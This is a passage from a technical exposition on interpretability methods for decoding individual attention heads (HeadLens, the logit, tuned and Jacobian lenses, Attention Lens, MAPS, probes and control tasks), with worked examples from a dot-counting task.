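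The test supports the ranking for the group as a whole. It doesn't show that every head in the top 10% matters, because a head whose output is tiny but points in the right direction would also get a high score.

### How HeadLens decodes a write

The logit lens also assumes that a head in layer 16 writes in the form that the unembedding decodes. HeadLens avoids this assumption by adding a translator, which Che and colleagues train and apply in two phases.

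In the first phase, they train one translator for each of the 28 layers. Its input is the layer's whole attention output $a_\ell = \sum_h p_h$, taken after the output matrix and before the model adds it to the residual stream. The translator has the same form and starting point as in the tuned lens,

$$T_\ell(a) = a W_\ell + b_\ell,$$

with a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix $W_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$. Training adjusts these two so that the decoded distribution

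$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(T_\ell(a_\ell))\, W_U\big)$$

comes close to the model's final distribution $p$. As written, the loss is $D_{\text{KL}}(q_\ell \,\|\, p)$, the reverse of the order in the tuned lens. It penalises the translator most for favouring tokens that the model considers very unlikely, and less for missing some of the tokens that the model considers possible.

The second phase involves no training. Che and colleagues take one head's write and put it through the same translator, normalisation and unembedding:

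$$q_h = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(p_h W_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U\big).$$

(The main text of the paper leaves out the normalisation, while the appendix includes it.)

The argument for this design is that no translator is trained on individual heads, so none can learn to make a particular head resemble the model's answer. According to Che and colleagues, heads that write useful information should therefore decode to clear tokens, while heads that contribute little "naturally produce weak or incoherent signals". The formula allows a direct test of that claim.

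### What a weak head decodes to

Multiply the write by $k$ and let $k$ shrink towards zero. The term $k\,p_h W_\ell$ vanishes, but $b_\ell$ does not:

$$\text{norm}(k\,p_h W_\ell + b_\ell) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{norm}(b_\ell).$$

A head that writes almost nothing decodes to whichever tokens the translator's constant term $b_\ell$ gives the highest scores. All heads in a layer share the translator, so every weak head in that layer gets the same list. The list can still be specific when $b_\ell$ is short, because normalisation scales it up to full length. Leaving out the normalisation, as the paper's main text does, doesn't remove the problem, since the decoder still returns $b_\ell W_U$.

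Suppose the translator in head C's layer has the identity as its matrix and $b = (0, 0.5, 0, 0)$, which slightly favours "seven".

| Reading | Head C's write | The same write × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to "three" minus "seven" | 1.33 | 0.013 |
| Logit lens, probability of "three" | 87% | 87% |
| HeadLens, probability of "three" | 84% | 14% |

Unlike the logit lens, HeadLens responds to the size of the write, but in the wrong way for this purpose. The weakened head now appears to favour "seven" with 86% confidence. The reading switches once the write falls below an eighth of its original size, because the constant then outweighs it.

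Training on counting images could make $b_\ell$ favor number tokens. A translator that ignored its input would do best by predicting the tokens that are common among the model's answers, and here those are numbers. So the constant could by itself put number tokens near the top of a weak head's list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. It compares decoders on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and finds that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant vector, which is the same for every input. With the constant removed, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings.

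That finding concerns a translator for the full residual stream, trained on ordinary text, so it may not carry over. The worry is also weaker for much of the counting model, because Che and colleagues found that HeadLens produced no number tokens on dot images in roughly the first 70% of layers. If the constants in those layers had favoured numbers, decoding the weak heads would have produced number tokens.

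The results for late layers are less clear. L26H8 decodes to "1" whenever the image contains any object, and Che and colleagues interpret it as a detector of existence. A small contribution from the head, combined with a constant in the translator that favours "1", could produce the same result. Decoding a vector of zeros with the layer-26 translator would help decide between these explanations, because it would show what the constant produces without the head. Running the same check on every layer would take seconds.

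### From whole layers to single heads

The translator is also trained on sums of 28 head writes but then used to decode single writes. If the writes had equal lengths, their sum would be $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$ times as long as each write if they were perpendicular to one another, and 28 times as long if they all pointed the same way. In either case, the constant is much larger relative to a single write than to the sums that determined its size.

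Decoding the heads one at a time also counts the constant too often. In a model without output biases,

$$\sum_{h=1}^{28} T_\ell(p_h) = a_\ell W_\ell + 28\,b_\ell, \qquad\text{but}\qquad T_\ell(a_\ell) = a_\ell W_\ell + b_\ell.$$

A simple repair is to freeze the scale, as direct logit attribution does, by running the translator on the whole attention output and recording $s_T = \text{rms}(T_\ell(a_\ell))$. Head $h$ then contributes $(p_h W_\ell \cdot u_v)/s_T$, and the constant gets its own term. These terms add up to the translator's logit for the whole block, and a write one hundredth the size contributes one hundredth as much, so weak heads would give weak signals.

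Even with the repair, the matrix can learn to use directions that the model doesn't use. Heads in a layer often vary together, and the translator can use any direction in their sum that predicts the model's answer. In the two-head model from the previous section, the attention outputs were $(2, 1, 3, 4)$ for three dots and $(1, 2, 3, 2)$ for seven dots. Head A's first two coordinates determined the answer, but the translator could also use coordinate 4, which head B changed and the unembedding ignored.

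Now add later layers that make the model more confident without using coordinate 4. To match the sharper output, the translator has to widen the gap between "three" and "seven". Leaving normalisation aside, its first step of gradient descent changes the weights on that gap in proportion to the difference between the two training vectors:

$$(2,1,3,4) - (1,2,3,2) = (1, -1, 0, 2).$$

This step changes coordinate 4 the most. Afterwards, the translator turns head B's write into a push towards "three" on the first image and towards "seven" on the second. Head B now looks like a counting head, even though removing it would not change the model's answers. The shared translator has much less freedom than a separate map for every head, but it still learns from correlation.

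A third difficulty arises when heads' writes cancel. If head A always adds a component that head B removes, the sum never contains it, so the translator isn't trained on it. The translator's matrix starts as the identity, so it will tend to leave that component unchanged, and HeadLens will decode that part of each write much as the logit lens would.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a translator that reflects what later layers do with a vector, so they computed one from the model's derivatives. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream at $t$ and at later positions. For a small enough change the relationship is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next, so they took the average:

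$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right].$$

They used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data. With the matrix arranged to multiply row vectors, the Jacobian lens is

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{\ell} J_\ell)\, W_U\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens.

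Gurnee and colleagues apply the lens to the full residual stream, but its definition also suits a single head's write. Deleting a head subtracts $p_h$ from the stream, so $-p_h J_\ell$ estimates the deletion's average effect on the final stream, including effects that pass through later heads and MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out. The lens has no constant vector, so it doesn't give all weak heads the same tokens. Like the logit lens, it normalises and so discards the size of the write. Dividing by the frozen scale $s$ instead would preserve the size.

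The estimate is reliable only for small changes and only on average, so the effect of a large write on a particular prompt can be quite different. Measuring that effect still requires an intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea, including two-step questions, arithmetic, and rhymes planned ahead. It ranked the intermediate word higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions. On those questions, removing the direction it assigned to the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. *J-Space* (2026) reports a small reproduction on an open model, Gemma-3-4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spider" appeared under the logit lens only after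 layer 26 of 34, while "spiders" appeared under the Jacobian lens at layer 21.

The Jacobian lens, though, was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they designed the lens to show what a vector makes the model likely to say at some point, rather than what it will say next.

An informal attempt to reproduce the lens on GPT-2 was less encouraging. With 30 sequences, and again with 150, the lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. It also did worse at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium. These results agree with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, but the lens also did worse on the next five tokens of the text, which is harder to explain because the Jacobian averages over later positions. The attempt didn't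 test unspoken intermediate words, where the lens had done best, and the logit lens already works well on GPT-2, leaving less to correct. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the lens will improve readings in the small models used in much head-level research.

### The position of the write

The Jacobian lens's average over later positions also affects which heads it suits. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the two lenses in Gemma-3-4B-it by using their directions to edit the residual stream. In one set of prompts, the model had to name a country's capital. Adding the logit lens's direction for a different capital at the last position, where the model produces the answer, changed the answer in at least 90% of cases from layer 7 onward. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only at layer 28.

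At the position of the country's name, the result was the opposite. Swapping one country for another along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the new country's capital in 73% of pairs at layer 20, compared with 2% for the logit lens's directions. Random edits of the same size never worked. Zahedi and colleagues explain that the logit lens's direction makes the model output a word at the current position, while the Jacobian lens's direction makes the word available for the model to reason with at later positions.

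The important counting heads write to the last position of the prompt, so the unembedding may be a better guide to their direct effect than the average Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a version of the lens restricted to $t' = t$, which measures only the effect on the same position and would be a closer match for these heads. The choice of lens probably matters little for L26H26, which is two layers from the end, because all the lenses converge in the last few layers, but it could matter much more for L19H23.

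Averaging over contexts works poorly for ambiguous words. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the Jacobian lens ranked a country's name first or second at the name's own position from layer 1. It ranked the ordinary words in antonym and translation prompts only about 200th at their own positions at layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the average retains the effects a word has in every context, and "flat", with 24 senses, has few such effects. The study did not include number words, but they could have a similar problem, since "one" is often a pronoun.

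### A lens made from OCR heads

Feucht and colleagues built a decoder out of the heads they had found. They multiplied each head's value matrix by its output slice and added up the products for the top 10% of heads, in whatever layers those heads occurred:

$$L = \sum_{h \in \text{OCR}} W_V^h W_O^h.$$

The researchers decode a residual-stream vector $x$ by computing $\text{softmax}(\text{norm}(xL)\,W_U)$. The result shows approximately what the chosen heads would jointly write if they all attended to the position of $x$. This decoding requires no training, although the researchers used labelled images to choose the heads.

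Forcing the OCR heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing made the model answer "feathers", which gave reason to expect more than transcription. The lens also produced words for image patches without text. On COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, it distinguished images with an object from images without it, starting at layer 0, where the logit lens gave mostly noise. The effect was weaker with the weights of all the heads than with those of the OCR heads alone.

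The lens did less well at locating objects, which was scored as the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. In Qwen3-VL-8B it scored 0.190, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for a lens made from random heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may store information about the whole image in arbitrary patches, which would lower the score of any method that looks for an object where it appears.

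HeadLens and the logit lens decode what a head has written, while the OCR-head lens decodes what a group of heads could extract from a position. The OCR-head lens leaves out the attention weights, so a clear reading doesn't mean that any head attended to that position on a given prompt. It also feeds early-layer vectors into value matrices that normally receive late-layer ones. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the order of layers is largely interchangeable. As a stronger check, they edited images' internal representations in the subspace that the lens reads. After one such edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod. This result shows that the decoded words were more than an artefact of the decoder, though not every head would be expected to pass such a test.

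### Reading a head from its weights alone

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, go further and decode a head without any input. Their method, MAPS, replaces the residual stream with the model's table of token embeddings $E$:

$$M = E\, W_V W_O^h\, W_U.$$

The result is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". To find heads that map countries to capitals, MAPS takes a list of known pairs and counts how often the capital is among the highest-scoring tokens in the country's row (the top 10 for most relations and models). Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs pass.

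They then compared these scores with the heads' outputs on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, and it stayed at 0.85 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. For mapping a word to its last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some heads evidently behave differently in context, which can't be predicted from the weights alone. They also decoded the heads' real outputs with the same unembedding as MAPS, so a high correlation supports using embeddings in place of the residual stream, but not the choice of decoder.

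Removing heads is a better test of the whole method. A model answered 97% of questions about capitals correctly, but none after Elhelo and Geva zeroed the outputs of the heads that MAPS had selected for that relation. It still answered 95% correctly when they removed the same number of random heads instead. Removing the selected heads barely changed performance on other tasks, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The effect was weaker for the copying relation, where accuracy fell from 100% to 68%, so other heads or MLPs must be able to do part of the copying.

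Unlike the other decoders, MAPS can reveal functions that a head never performs on the prompts a researcher chooses. But it needs a vocabulary for the head's inputs as well as its outputs. The embedding table has a row for "France" but none for a patch of white canvas with two black dots. For a head such as L19H23, which takes its information from image patches, the table $M$ can show what the head would do with words but not what it does with those patches.

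## What a probe trained on a single head can fit

All the decoders described so far end in the model's own unembedding, and none has parameters reserved for one head. Attention Lens instead trains a separate map from each head's output to the vocabulary, with every entry set by training. A map this flexible can predict the model's answer from many kinds of regularity in a head's output, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing what it would produce for a head that contributes nothing.

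### Attention Lens

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, developed the method on GPT-2 Small. Their lens for head $h$ is a matrix $L_h$ with one row for each dimension of the residual stream and one column for each of about 50,000 tokens. If $o_h$ is the head's output, the decoded distribution is

$$q_h = \text{softmax}(o_h L_h),$$

and training adjusts $L_h$ to make $D_{\text{KL}}(q_h \,\|\, p)$ as small as possible on average, where $p$ is the model's final distribution. HeadLens later used the same order of arguments.

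The researchers trained 144 lenses, one per head. Each has about 38 million parameters, for a total of about 5.5 billion, or 34 times the parameter count they give for the model. They trained each lens for about 250,000 steps on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The 12 lenses of one layer took about 1,200 hours of GPU time, which comes to 14,400 hours for the whole model. Because training took so much compute, they asked whether neighbouring layers could share lenses.

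The same group had earlier decoded heads by applying the unembedding directly to their outputs. In *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, a master's thesis that covers both projects, Sakarvadia (2024) calls this a useful first tool but warns that representational drift could make it inaccurate. The case for a learned lens is that the unembedding was trained only on the residual stream after the last layer, so there is little reason to expect it to suit vectors from the middle of the model. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider the assumption that it suits these vectors the main limitation of decoding with the unembedding.

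Sakarvadia and colleagues' direct evidence is thin. They compared the two decoders' token lists, showing head 11 in layer 10 as their example, and judged the lens's lists richer. An experiment in the thesis offers some indirect support. Sakarvadia took prompts that refer to something without naming it, such as one about the location of the world's largest coral reef system, and added a vector for the missing name to the output of an attention layer. Across seven models and two datasets, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 182% at the best settings when the unembedding supplied the vector, and by 882% when the vector came from running the name through the model's own earlier layers. Vectors in the form that the layer normally handles worked better than vectors in the form of the final layer. But these gains are relative, and on one dataset GPT-2 Small started from an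 average probability of under 0.1%, so small absolute changes could produce large percentages.

The lens does not always improve on the simpler method, even in its own examples. Given a prompt about what the first Black president of the United States was a member of, GPT-2 Small continues with "Ku Klux Klan". The lens for head 8 in layer 9 puts "Confederacy" and "Confederate" among its top 50 tokens, which Sakarvadia and colleagues present as a clue to the source of the bias. The thesis also decodes this head with the plain unembedding, on almost the same prompt, and the resulting list includes "KKK", "NAACP" and "racial", so the simpler method would have led to the same head.

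Sakarvadia and colleagues also had doubts about their training target. They trained their lenses to imitate the model's prediction, but earlier work suggested that attention heads retrieve knowledge, so they suspected that a lens should instead bring out what is relevant to the model's input. They left that alternative for later, along with a causal evaluation that they called essential. For the evaluation, they planned to use causal basis extraction, the tuned lens paper's test of whether the directions that influence a lens also influence the model.

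### What the lens takes as input

Che and colleagues compared HeadLens with their own version of Attention Lens, which bypasses the output matrix. This bypass is one of their main objections to Attention Lens, but the original's input is almost certainly the head write, which already includes the output matrix.

The lens's size is the first sign that it takes its input from the residual stream rather than the head activation. A matrix from GPT-2 Small's residual stream to its vocabulary has 768 × 50,257 ≈ 38.6 million entries, in line with the stated 38 million. A matrix from the head activation would have only 64 × 50,257 ≈ 3.2 million. A poster by Pettyjohn, who later rewrote the software, gives 463 million parameters for a set of lenses, which is 12 times 38.6 million, or one lens for each head in a layer.

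Size alone leaves one loophole. Since 12 × 64 = 768, a head activation padded with zeros would also have the right length. The thesis closes it by defining the output of a head as

$$h^{\ell,j} = A^{\ell,j}\big(R^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,j}\big) W_O^{\ell,j},$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights and $R$ the residual stream. The last factor is the head's slice of the output matrix, so this is the head write, and $o_h = p_h$.

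The version that Che and colleagues built for Qwen2.5-VL-7B differs in a second way. It maps the head activation to a vector as long as the residual stream, then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$q_h = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(z_h W_h + b_h)\, W_U\big).$$

| | Original Attention Lens | Version by Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
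| Input | Head write (768 numbers) | Head activation (128 numbers) |
| Learned output | Scores for about 50,000 tokens | A vector of 3,584 numbers |
| Uses the model's unembedding | No | Yes |
| Parameters per head | 38 million | 0.46 million |
| Number of heads | 144 | 784 |
| Total parameters | 5.5 billion | 362 million |

The original lens design had to be changed because it would need 3,584 × 152,064 ≈ 545 million parameters for each head of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or 427 billion for all the heads.

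Most of those parameters would not affect any reading. In GPT-2 Small, a head's writes lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Since $p_h L_h = z_h (W_O^h L_h)$, the lens acts only through the 64 × 50,257 matrix $W_O^h L_h$, which leaves 92% of its degrees of freedom without effect. Later variants have fewer parameters. *Table manners at scale* (Pettyjohn, 2025) introduces a more efficient one called Lora Lens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) replaces the full matrix of a tuned lens with a low-rank one and attaches it to residual, attention or MLP vectors. A rank-384 lens matched the model's output about as well as the full-rank lens with the same number of parameters, and the difference was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

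### Removing toxic words with the lens

A year after the original paper, Pettyjohn's *Mind Your Manners* came closest to a causal test by using retrained lenses to make GPT-2 Small's output less toxic. Training the new lenses took about 21,000 steps and 120 GPU hours per layer, a tenth of the original time. Pettyjohn ran the model on 500 toxic prompts, decoded every head, and counted how many of each head's top 50 tokens appeared in a dictionary of toxic words. Pettyjohn then targeted the heads with the highest counts.

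For a target head, Pettyjohn used the unembedding to combine the toxic tokens from the head's list into a single vector, then subtracted a multiple of that vector from the head's output. Toxicity, as scored by a separate classifier, fell by about 29.1%, while perplexity rose by 5.2%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the model's average loss, so a rise means the model predicts ordinary text less well. Building the vector from the whole dictionary instead of the head's list made the model collapse.

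The result shows that the lens can produce a useful list of words, but it is much weaker evidence that the lens found the right heads. A vector $m$ built with the unembedding has the dimension of the residual stream, so it must be subtracted from the head's write to that stream. Since later layers receive only the sum of the writes, subtracting $m$ from one head has the same effect as subtracting it from any other head in the layer. Within a layer, the choice of head matters only through the words that its lens contributed to $m$. Subtracting $m$ would make those words less probable even if the lens had picked the wrong heads, because $m$ is made of the directions that the unembedding uses to score them.

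The comparison with the dictionary is also confounded, because a whole dictionary has far more tokens than the toxic part of a list of 50, and the Pettyjohn poster reports that vectors made from more tokens damage language modelling more. Two further comparisons would isolate what the lens adds. One would build $m$ from the same number of randomly chosen toxic words, and the other from toxic words that the plain unembedding finds in the same head.

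### How many examples a linear map can fit

Che and colleagues argue that a separate probe for each head is free to fit whatever linear relationship best approximates the model's output. The degree of freedom depends on the number of inputs.

Take an affine map $f(z) = zW + b$ and $n$ head activations, each of length $d$. Append a 1 to every activation and stack them into an $n \times (d+1)$ matrix $\tilde Z$. Stack $b$ under $W$ to get $\Theta$. An exact fit to a table of targets $Y$ requires

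$$\tilde Z\, \Theta = Y.$$

If $n \le d+1$ and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the rows of $\tilde Z$ are linearly independent and a solution exists for every $Y$. A probe on one GPT-2 Small head can therefore fit any targets for up to 65 such examples, and a probe on one Qwen2.5-VL-7B head can do so for up to 129.

Beyond that point, each extra example adds a weighted sum of rows of $\tilde Z$ that equals zero, and the probe can fit the targets exactly only if the same weighted sum of the targets is also zero. For example, a probe with one input can exactly fit targets at the points 1, 2 and 3 only if $y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3 = 0$. The comparison between HeadLens and the per-head probes used 2,000 images, which impose 1,871 such conditions on each output coordinate of a probe with 128 inputs.

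A fit need not be exact to be misleading, so it also helps to know how close a probe can come to meaningless targets. Suppose someone shuffles the targets among the images, then fits each coordinate by least squares. The expected share of the variance that the fit explains is

$$\frac{d}{n-1} = \frac{128}{1999} \approx 6.4\%.$$

Choosing the right label is easier than hitting an exact target. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with an offset can produce half of all possible two-way labellings of $2(d+1)$ points in general position, which is 258 points here and still far short of 2,000. Memorising individual examples is hardly a concern for lenses trained on 250,000 steps of book text.

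A probe can only use differences that are present in the head's output. If that output is the same for images with three dots and images with seven, no probe can distinguish them.

### Any code will do

The probe can freely assign a meaning to each vector. A counting task has ten answers, so it has ten average activations, one for each count, which is well within the limit of 129. If the averages are in general position, an affine map can send them to any ten targets in any order. If the activations for individual images also stay close enough to their averages, the same head can support one probe that outputs the right number and another that outputs the numbers in a scrambled order. Swapping the columns of a classifier's weight matrix turns one into the other without loss of accuracy.

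In the earlier two-head example, both heads had the activation $(2,1)$ on the three-dot image and $(1,2)$ on the seven-dot image, but only head A affected the answer. A probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gets 1 and −1, so it classifies both images correctly from either head. A probe with the opposite sign would be just as accurate if the labels "three" and "seven" were swapped.

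A probe trained on the model's real outputs learns the unscrambled version, which hides the problem. Suppose we multiply head A's slice by −1, so that on the three-dot image it writes $(-2,-1,0,-3)$ and pushes the model towards "seven". The model might still answer "three" because other heads outweigh head A. A probe trained on head A would then learn the opposite sign and decode the write as "three". The unembedding, whose weights are fixed, would correctly give "seven" the higher score.

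The probe also doesn't need the head to represent number. Che and colleagues drew each dot with a radius of 4 pixels, so every dot adds about 50 black pixels to the image. If a head's output depends only on the amount of black, a probe can still produce the correct count from it.

### Recovering the activation from the write

The original Attention Lens places the probe after the output matrix. This does not change what the probe can fit, as long as the head's slice of that matrix has full rank.

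Write $S$ for the slice $W_O^h$, a $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ matrix. Full rank means that its rows are linearly independent, in which case $SS^{\top}$ has an inverse. Define

$$S^{+} = S^{\top}(SS^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad SS^{+} = I.$$

Multiplying the write by this matrix recovers the activation: $p_h S^{+} = z_h S S^{+} = z_h$. For every probe on the activation, there is then a probe on the write with identical outputs,

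$$z_h W + b = p_h\,(S^{+}W) + b.$$

Conversely, a probe $p_h V + c$ on the write equals the probe $z_h (SV) + c$ on the activation, so the two families contain the same functions.

Head B's slice in the two-head example has the rows $(0,0,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$. On the three-dot image it writes $(0,0,3,1)$. Half the sum of the last two coordinates is 2 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the activation $(2,1)$. A probe on the write can classify both images correctly from the sign of coordinate 4 alone, although head B adds nothing to either answer's logit.

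A slice with random entries has full rank with probability 1, and slices in trained models should rarely be exactly rank-deficient. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also relies on full rank when it compares the subspaces that heads use, because its formula inverts a product of each head's weight matrix with its transpose.

An inverse can exist and still be impractical to use. The singular values of $S$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the activation along a set of perpendicular directions. If one of them is 0.01, a probe on the write needs weights 100 times larger to get the same effect from that direction. Gradient descent also takes longer to find them. A step on $V$ changes the equivalent probe $SV$ by

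$$\Delta(SV) = -\eta\, SS^{\top} z_h^{\top} g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient at the probe's output. Learning along a direction with singular value $\sigma$ is therefore $\sigma^2$ times as fast as it would be for a probe on the activation. A direction that the slice shrinks to a tenth learns at a hundredth of the speed. With a limited number of steps, or a penalty on large weights, a probe on the write will tend to miss information that the head barely writes.

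The spread of the head's writes over a set of prompts is a better measure than singular values of which directions a probe could use in practice. Singular values are easy to compute, but unlike the spread, they depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

### Separate training for each head

Sharing a translator does not limit the available functions either, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each layer has 28 heads with activations of length 128, and 28 × 128 = 3,584, so the full output matrix is square. If it has an inverse, then for any 28 per-head matrices $W_1, \dots, W_{28}$ there is one translator matrix that reproduces them all:

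$$T = W_O^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} W_1 \\ \vdots \\ W_{28} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_h T = z_h W_h \ \text{ for every head.}$$

Only the constants differ, because the shared translator has one for the layer and each probe has its own. The two methods so have almost the same number of parameters, about 360 million for the shared translator and 362 million for the probes.

The important difference is therefore that HeadLens is trained to fit the heads' combined output, while Attention Lens is trained to fit each head alone. Ignoring normalisation and the softmax, HeadLens amounts to one regression with many predictors, and Attention Lens to a separate single-predictor regression for each head.

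Suppose the model's answer depends on a signal $s$ that is either 1 or −1. One head outputs $s$ exactly, and a second outputs $s$ plus unrelated noise of the same variance. A joint regression gives the first head a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A separate regression on the second head gives it a weight of 0.5 and explains half the variance, because that regression doesn't include the first head. If many heads in a model have some access to the answer, separate probes will make many heads look informative.

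Joint training is only a partial remedy. If two heads output exactly the same signal, many ways of dividing the credit between them fit equally well, and the result depends on where training starts. This is why the shared translator in the two-head example gave credit to head B. But Che and colleagues are right that fitting every head's output to the final answer is a poor way to separate the heads' roles. This objection is stronger than their point about the output matrix, and it also applies to the original Attention Lens.

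### The reading from an uninformative head

A lens trained on a head with no information about the model's answer minimizes its loss by learning to output the same distribution $q$ on every prompt. The direction of the KL divergence determines which $q$ is best.

With the tuned lens's order, the average loss separates into two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the ordinary average of the model's output distributions. Then

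$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. The best constant is the arithmetic mean.

Attention Lens and HeadLens use the opposite order. Define the normalised geometric mean

$$g(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}\log p(v)\big), \qquad Z = \sum_v \exp\big(\mathbb{E}\log p(v)\big).$$

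Expanding the divergence and substituting $\mathbb{E}\log p(v) = \log g(v) + \log Z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, g) - \log Z.$$

The best constant is now $g$, and its loss is $-\log Z$.

The two means can have different top tokens. Suppose half the images have three dots and half have seven, and the model always assigns a little probability to "five".

| Token | Model, three dots | Model, seven dots | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
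|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three" | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| "seven" | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| "five" | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The arithmetic mean splits its probability between the model's two answers. The geometric mean puts 62% on "five", which the model never chooses, because each of the other two answers has one near-zero probability that makes its geometric mean small. With the loss that Attention Lens uses, a head that carries no information about the image would appear to favour "five", with a loss of $-\ln 0.159 \approx 1.84$.

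A similar pattern may be visible in GPT-2 Small. When Sakarvadia and colleagues gave it a harmless request to correct a sentence's grammar, the lens for head 8 in layer 9 produced a newline, an opening parenthesis, "and", "a" and "in". An opening parenthesis is seldom the most likely next token, but it is possible almost anywhere, and a geometric mean favors tokens like that. When they added an instruction to print "Nazi", the list filled with words such as "German" and "Reich", so the lens was clearly responding to the head. The list for the harmless request can't be attributed to the lens alone, though, because in the thesis the plain unembedding gives a similar list for this head on a question about the world's largest country.

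Whether a decoder can output these constants depends on its form. The documentation for the Tuned Lens software points out that an unembedding cannot produce every possible set of logits, because the hidden vector is shorter than the vocabulary. This can rule out the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean fits better, because averaging log-probabilities amounts to averaging logits, and the average of the model's logits is what the unembedding returns for the average of its normalised final vectors $x$:

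$$g = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{norm}(x)]\, W_U\big).$$

In Che and colleagues' version, the probe's constant $b_h$ can point in this direction. The normalisation then scales it up to full length. An average of different vectors is shorter than that, so the decoded constant would be more confident than the geometric mean.

Accuracy also has a baseline. A lens that always outputs the same top token agrees with the model as often as the model chooses that token, so the best constant lens scores the share of prompts with the model's most common answer. For a model that counts perfectly on images spread evenly over ten counts, this is 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers about 54% of Che and colleagues' polygon images correctly, so its answers could be lopsided and the baseline higher. If its answer were "five" on a quarter of the images, a lens could score 25% without any information from its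 head. The geometric mean may do worse than the baseline, as in the example above, where its accuracy is zero.

### Control tasks

The constant baseline gives the score for a head without information. Detecting a probe that gets its score by memorising requires a different check, and the standard one comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019).

The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag, so that "ran" might always count as an adjective. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

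They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the widespread use of transformers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and more than 21 points on the control task, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second, but the second was more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

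For counting heads, a control task that gives each count a random digit, so that three dots always mean "eight", would not be informative. A linear probe would do just as well on this task as on the real one, since rearranging its columns is enough to fit the new labels. Selectivity would therefore be zero even for a head that represents the count perfectly.

A better control assigns the random digits to individual layouts of dots. An experimenter could draw each layout several times in different colours, train the probe on some of the drawings and test it on the rest. Two layouts with three dots would usually have different digits, so the count would not help predict the digit. The number of layouts also matters, because a probe with 128 inputs can fit up to 129 layouts exactly if their activations are in general position and don't change with colour. An experiment with only 100 layouts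 could therefore make any head look unselective.

In the two-head example, both heads' activations depend only on the count. If each layout is randomly labeled "three" or "seven", a probe must give the same answer for all layouts with the same count, so it is right about half the time. On the real task it is always right. Heads A and B therefore both have a selectivity of about 50 points, so the check does not distinguish them, even though removing head B leaves the model's answers unchanged.

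## The two methods compared on a counting task

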